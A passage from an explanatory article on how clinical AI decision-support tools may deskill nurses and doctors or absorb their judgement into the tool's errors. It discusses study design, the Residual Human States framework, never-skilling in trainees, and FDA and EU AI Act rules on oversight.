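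A study on one ward is too small to detect modest effects. Suppose 30 nurses who used the tool and 30 who didn't each judge 20 cases, that about 70 per cent of answers are correct, and that nurses' underlying accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would extend about 7 points either way. The hospital would usually detect a 10-point effect but would probably miss one as small as the 3.2-point gain from annotated lung scans. A result that isn't statistically significant would therefore not show that the tool hadn't changed the nurses' judgement. Trattner asks researchers to decide in advance how small a difference would count as none.

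Average accuracy can also hide absorption, so a hospital should calculate the transfer effect separately for cases that the tool gets wrong. An experiment by Vicente and colleagues roughly illustrates this, although the students always took the unaided test second, straight after using the AI. On samples the AI got wrong, they were right 65 per cent of the time with it and 74 per cent without it, compared with 99 per cent for the control group. The removal cost was therefore −9 points and the transfer effect −25, so switching the AI off helped a little but left most of the gap with the control group. On other samples the transfer effect was about +2.

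### More than accuracy

The Residual Human States framework, which Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues published in October 2026, is meant to describe everything relevant that a person carries away from working with an AI. Its example list has six parts: competence, judgement or strategy, reliance, motivation and self-monitoring, bias, and agency, meaning practical control over one's decisions. Evaluators mark each part as higher, lower or practically the same as under the comparison history. A nurse might be higher on competence because she now notices fast breathing, higher on bias because she underestimates the risk to drowsy patients, and unchanged on reliance. An average score would combine her gain in competence and her increased bias into one number.

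The framework also allows for effects of order. A nurse who learns to assess patients alone and then gets the tool may end up with different skills from one who starts with the tool and later works without it, even if both see the same patients. The framework also requires each result to be reported with the date it was measured, because a difference may fade or grow afterwards.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues favour what they call governable dependence, in which people rely on a tool openly but keep the abilities their role still needs. They leave each profession to decide which abilities those are, which is the hard part for a hospital. Their framework hasn't been tested as a whole, because the four studies they applied it to had other purposes. Each extra dimension adds testing time and another chance of finding a difference by accident, so most wards would do better to choose two or three.

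### Trainees and never-skilling

The order of events matters most for trainees, who risk never-skilling, or failing to develop an ability at all. According to *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, trainees form their mental models of disease by struggling to reach diagnoses on their own, and an AI that supplies the diagnosis could let them skip that struggle. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, make a similar case about overreliance in early-career clinicians. A trainee who never developed a skill has no earlier level to return to, unlike an experienced doctor who has lost one, so comparing the trainee's work before and after the tool was introduced would not reveal the problem.

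*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of American health workers in which 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. These responses are not evidence that clinicians have actually lost skills.

On the other side, *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* argues that AI will augment physicians, though it accepts that overreliance may be especially harmful early in a career. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and an executive at the MetroHealth System, draws a parallel with keyhole and robotic surgery. He once worried that surgeons trained in these techniques wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, the technology can handle many of those complications without open surgery.

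The parallel holds for skills that a tool comes to replace reliably. It is much weaker for the skill of noticing when the tool is wrong, which a doctor needs as long as she is responsible for checking it. Chehade's surgeons could also see when an operation was going badly, but a trainee who accepts a wrong risk score may see nothing unusual.

Researchers would have to follow trainees for years, with and without AI, to observe never-skilling directly, and nobody seems to have done this. Short experiments have had mixed results. Trainees who had AI annotations on ten practice scans later read new scans slightly better alone, which counts against the idea that AI in training is always harmful. But those trainees were there to learn, whereas a junior doctor at the end of a shift mainly wants an answer, so much depends on the display. A display that shows the signal without the risk estimate may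 suit trainees best, though this is an inference from the nutrition experiments.

Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, propose deciding for each learner and each task whether AI should do the work, support it or not be used. They argue that rules for a whole year group can't make these distinctions, and cite a survey in which 85.5 per cent of graduate medical trainees already used AI tools but 97.1 per cent had received no formal instruction in them. Their proposal is untested, and it relies on trainees knowing what they can't yet do. They also cite a study of 157 first-year medical students in which at least 95 per cent overestimated their performance, so supervisors would probably have to make the decisions at first.

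The problem affects experienced clinicians as well as trainees. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that a doctor with decades of practice may know little about a particular presentation. A tool that always supplies the answer for a rare disease could keep her a beginner at diagnosing it.

### Do the rules favour simple signals?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued its current guidance on this kind of software on 29 January 2026. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is non-binding and explains a legal exemption. Software for health professionals doesn't count as a medical device if it meets four criteria:

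1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a continuous glucose reading.
2. It works with medical information about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It lets her review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

For the last of these, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs and explain their relevance, describe in plain language how the software works and how well it performed in studies, and point out missing or unexpected data for the patient. The inputs should be ones the user can be expected to understand. The FDA also wants developers to avoid information overload by putting the information most relevant to the decision first.

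A developer who wants the exemption therefore has some reason to use familiar inputs and display a few of them prominently. A breathing rate that a nurse counts during her round fits the criteria better than a continuous feed from a monitor. Familiar, prominent signals are also the easiest to learn, and a prominent one can keep a clinician from learning a fainter sign that accompanies it. The incentive is limited, though, because the FDA accepts complex AI models if the developer explains them, and much of the explanation can go in the labelling, which few nurses will see during a shift.

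Many of the tools in this field fall outside the exemption. Some, such as software that reads lung scans or colonoscopy video, do so because they analyse images. The FDA also excludes tools for time-critical decisions, because the user is unlikely to have time to review the reasons. Its example is a cardiovascular risk calculator, which would be a regulated device if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. The invented ward's tool, which predicts deterioration over the same period, would probably be one too. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, notes that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

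The FDA's stated concern is automation bias, and none of the four criteria covers what a clinician remembers afterwards. Asthma is a familiar input with a clear meaning, so a developer could display it in a way that satisfies the guidance and still teach doctors that asthma lowers risk. When describing the tool's limits, a careful developer would explain that the asthmatics in the data received intensive care, but they would first have to notice the problem.

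The European Union's AI Act addresses AI literacy, transparency and, for high-risk systems, human oversight. As adopted in 2024, its Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard it when necessary and stay aware of automation bias. A simple signal is one way to make output interpretable, but the Act doesn't require it. Trattner stresses that his measures are recommendations, not legal duties. They can still affect whether oversight works, because a doctor who has absorbed a tool's error will find its wrong output convincing even if she is free to overrule it.

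The US FDA intends to finalise its guidance on AI-enabled devices over the coming year, according to Taylor (2026). In an August 2026 discussion paper, the agency also asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them once they are on the market (FDA, 2026). Such monitoring would be a good opportunity to test staff without the tool, because what they learn from it shows only after months of use.
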